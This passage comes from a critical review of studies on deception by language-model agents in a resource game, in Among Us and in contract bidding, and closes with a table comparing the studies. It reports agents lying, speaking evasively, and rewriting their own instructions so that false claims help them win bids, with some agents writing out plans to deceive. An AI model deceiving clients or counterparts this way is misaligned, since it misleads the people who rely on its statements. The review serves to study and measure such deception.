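Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations, which accounts for most of the increase. Backstabs made up only 0.4% to 2%. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to mislead by evasion rather than by breaking promises of peace. Testing this would require dividing the number of backstabs by the number of promises of peace, because agents that seldom promise peace can't often break such promises.

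A mismatch may also reflect a change of plan, since the target may have grown stronger by the next turn. Or the agent may have had no plan. For example, an agent might announce an attack on one of its five neighbours every turn, then ignore the announcement and attack a random neighbour half the time and nobody otherwise. It would carry out only 10% of its announced attacks. Under the study's scheme, 50% of its declarations would count as bluffs, 40% as diversions and none as backstabs, even though the agent never tried to mislead anyone. Shuffling each agent's declarations across turns would show how many mismatches to expect if declarations and actions were unrelated.

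A receiver can also benefit from listening to a frequent liar. Suppose an agent attacks a certain neighbour in 10% of turns overall, but in 35% of turns after threatening to do so. A calibrated neighbour raises its estimate of the probability of an attack from 0.10 to 0.35 after a threat. If no attack follows, the threat has misled it by log2(0.90 ÷ 0.65), or 0.47 bit. If an attack follows, the neighbour gains 1.81 bits. It gains an average of 0.33 bit per threat, although 65% of the threats are false.

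In some conditions, the agents saw a record of how truthful each neighbour had been, so they could have discounted threats in this way. The researchers didn't measure what the agents expected after reading a declaration, so we can't tell whether they discounted the threats.

Enabling declarations cut the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, but the average share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. These changes may not all come from agents listening to each other, because each agent also saw its own previous declaration, which could have influenced its next action.

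Permission to lie raised the survival rate from 26% to 40% without records of truthfulness and from 32% to 47% with them. The permission could also have changed how agents fought or interpreted threats, so these increases don't show that lying helped. Replaying turns with true declarations in place of the lies would isolate the effect of lying.

The paper is inconsistent about another experiment, in which agents learned the true size of the biosphere. Its introduction states that this reduced both depletion and lying, but in the results the lie rate stayed between 65% and 70%, and in the runs that began with a large biosphere, the share preserved fell from 73% to 57%.

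### Evasive speech in Among Us

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* focuses on how agents speak. The agents all ran on Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, and played 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. In this game, a few impostors try to kill the other players, the crew, without being identified. At meetings, the surviving players speak and then vote on whom to eject.

Another language model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. In a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, while the two human coders' labels matched each other 73% of the time.

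The labels therefore describe language fairly reliably, but vague speech isn't always deceptive. A player who claims to have been near the storage room without really seeing what happened may be hiding a murder or telling the truth. In the study's breakdown by role, equivocation was also the most common label for the crew, who had no secret role to protect.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (rank correlation 0.57). The researchers interpret this as a response to suspicion. Longer games could produce the same correlation, since they allow more meetings, ejections and utterances of every kind.

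None of the types of deceptive speech predicted who won, so the study doesn't show that the senders gained. It also doesn't show that their words changed any votes or beliefs. An experimenter could test the effect on votes by deleting one utterance from a voter's conversation and rerunning the vote.

The researchers describe the impostors as "strategic misleaders" but conclude that their deception is "not deliberate lying". The frequency of vague speech can't establish whether the deception is deliberate, since a speaker can be vague on purpose.

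### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents adapt to competition. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract, and each has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only the bidders' public statements and chooses a winner. GPT-4o also plays an auditor that sees the private profiles and identifies false claims. After a session, a bidder reviews what happened, including its opponent's statements, and rewrites its own instructions without any change to the model's weights.

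The researchers tested six models, chosen from a leaderboard in October 2025. The table shows the results before and after rewriting when the prompt didn't mention deception.

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.36 to 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
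| Qwen3 Max | 0.08 to 0.44 | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. But these agents made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they adapted, so rewriting increased an existing behaviour. The researchers also allowed only one rewrite, too few to test whether a strategy would resist alternatives over many generations.

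The client's choices directly measure a receiver's actions, and the bidders clearly won more often after their instructions were rewritten. It is less clear whether their false claims were the reason. When the researchers told GPT-5 that it could deceive, the share of its turns with a falsehood rose to 78%, the same as after rewriting, but it won only 8% of bids, compared with 48% after rewriting. The rewritten instructions may have made its falsehoods more persuasive, or they may have improved its bids in other ways.

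The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty as they rewrote their instructions, but these agents still deceived, so they can't serve as an honest comparison group. Gemini won every bid under this guidance, and only about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood. However, Gemini and Kimi each made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without the guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

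They also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. They tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Qwen won every time when guided towards deception, and its win rate was 0.67 when guided towards honesty. If Qwen faced each scenario once, it won nine times with deceptive guidance and six times with honest guidance. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

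Because the strategies are written in plain language, an experimenter could remove the advice to exaggerate, keep the advice on pricing and presentation, and measure how much the falsehoods contributed. The auditor has access to the private profiles, so an experimenter could also replace each false claim with the truth and ask the client to choose again. The study didn't measure the client's beliefs.

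Ying and colleagues examined the agents' written reflections for evidence of intent. Without guidance towards honesty or deception, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. The reflections are better evidence of a plan than a count of false claims, because they shape the agent's next instructions. To show that the plan guides the bids, an experimenter would still have to change the plan and see whether the bids change.

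The agents also judged whether their own statements were deceptive. Without guidance towards deception, they identified every statement that the auditor had marked as deceptive. Ying and colleagues interpret this as perfect self-awareness, but an agent that labelled everything deceptive would score the same. With guidance towards deception, Gemini identified 67% of the marked statements and Qwen 70%. The researchers call this self-deception, but agents whose instructions present exaggeration as a legitimate tactic may apply the word "deceptive" less often.

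### Comparing the studies

The table below also includes four experiments from earlier sections: the matrix games, the hidden-role game Rescue the General, the dialogues scored by belief misalignment, and the two games with a causal test for deception. A blank cell means the study didn't measure that finding. Only Sahbane and colleagues have a result in every column, and their two games were very small.

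| Study | Belief moved from the truth | Action changed | Sender gained | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues, robots | | Yes, robots approached the light | | |
| Mitri and colleagues, robots | Information fell but stayed above zero | Yes, weak attraction to the light | Yes, by staying dark near food | |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, targets on a circle | | Yes, when interests overlapped enough | Yes with some overlap, no when the receiver exploited it | |
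| Noukhovitch and colleagues, negotiation | | | Yes, by hiding its proposals | |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok, mixed team | | Tested through the team's rewards | Tested through its own rewards | |
| Bhandary and colleagues, resource game | | Only for the channel as a whole | | |
| *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Among Us | | | No link between deceptive speech and winning | |
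| Ying and colleagues, bidding | | Client's choices changed, cause not isolated | Won more often, cause not isolated | Plans to deceive in written reflections |
| Lowe and colleagues, matrix games | | Hardly at all | | |
| Aitchison and colleagues, hidden roles | Possibly, but the intervals overlap | | Score rose with the deception bonus | |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, dialogues | Yes, as estimated by another model | | | |
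| Sahbane and colleagues, causal test | Yes, by the causal definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the causal definition |
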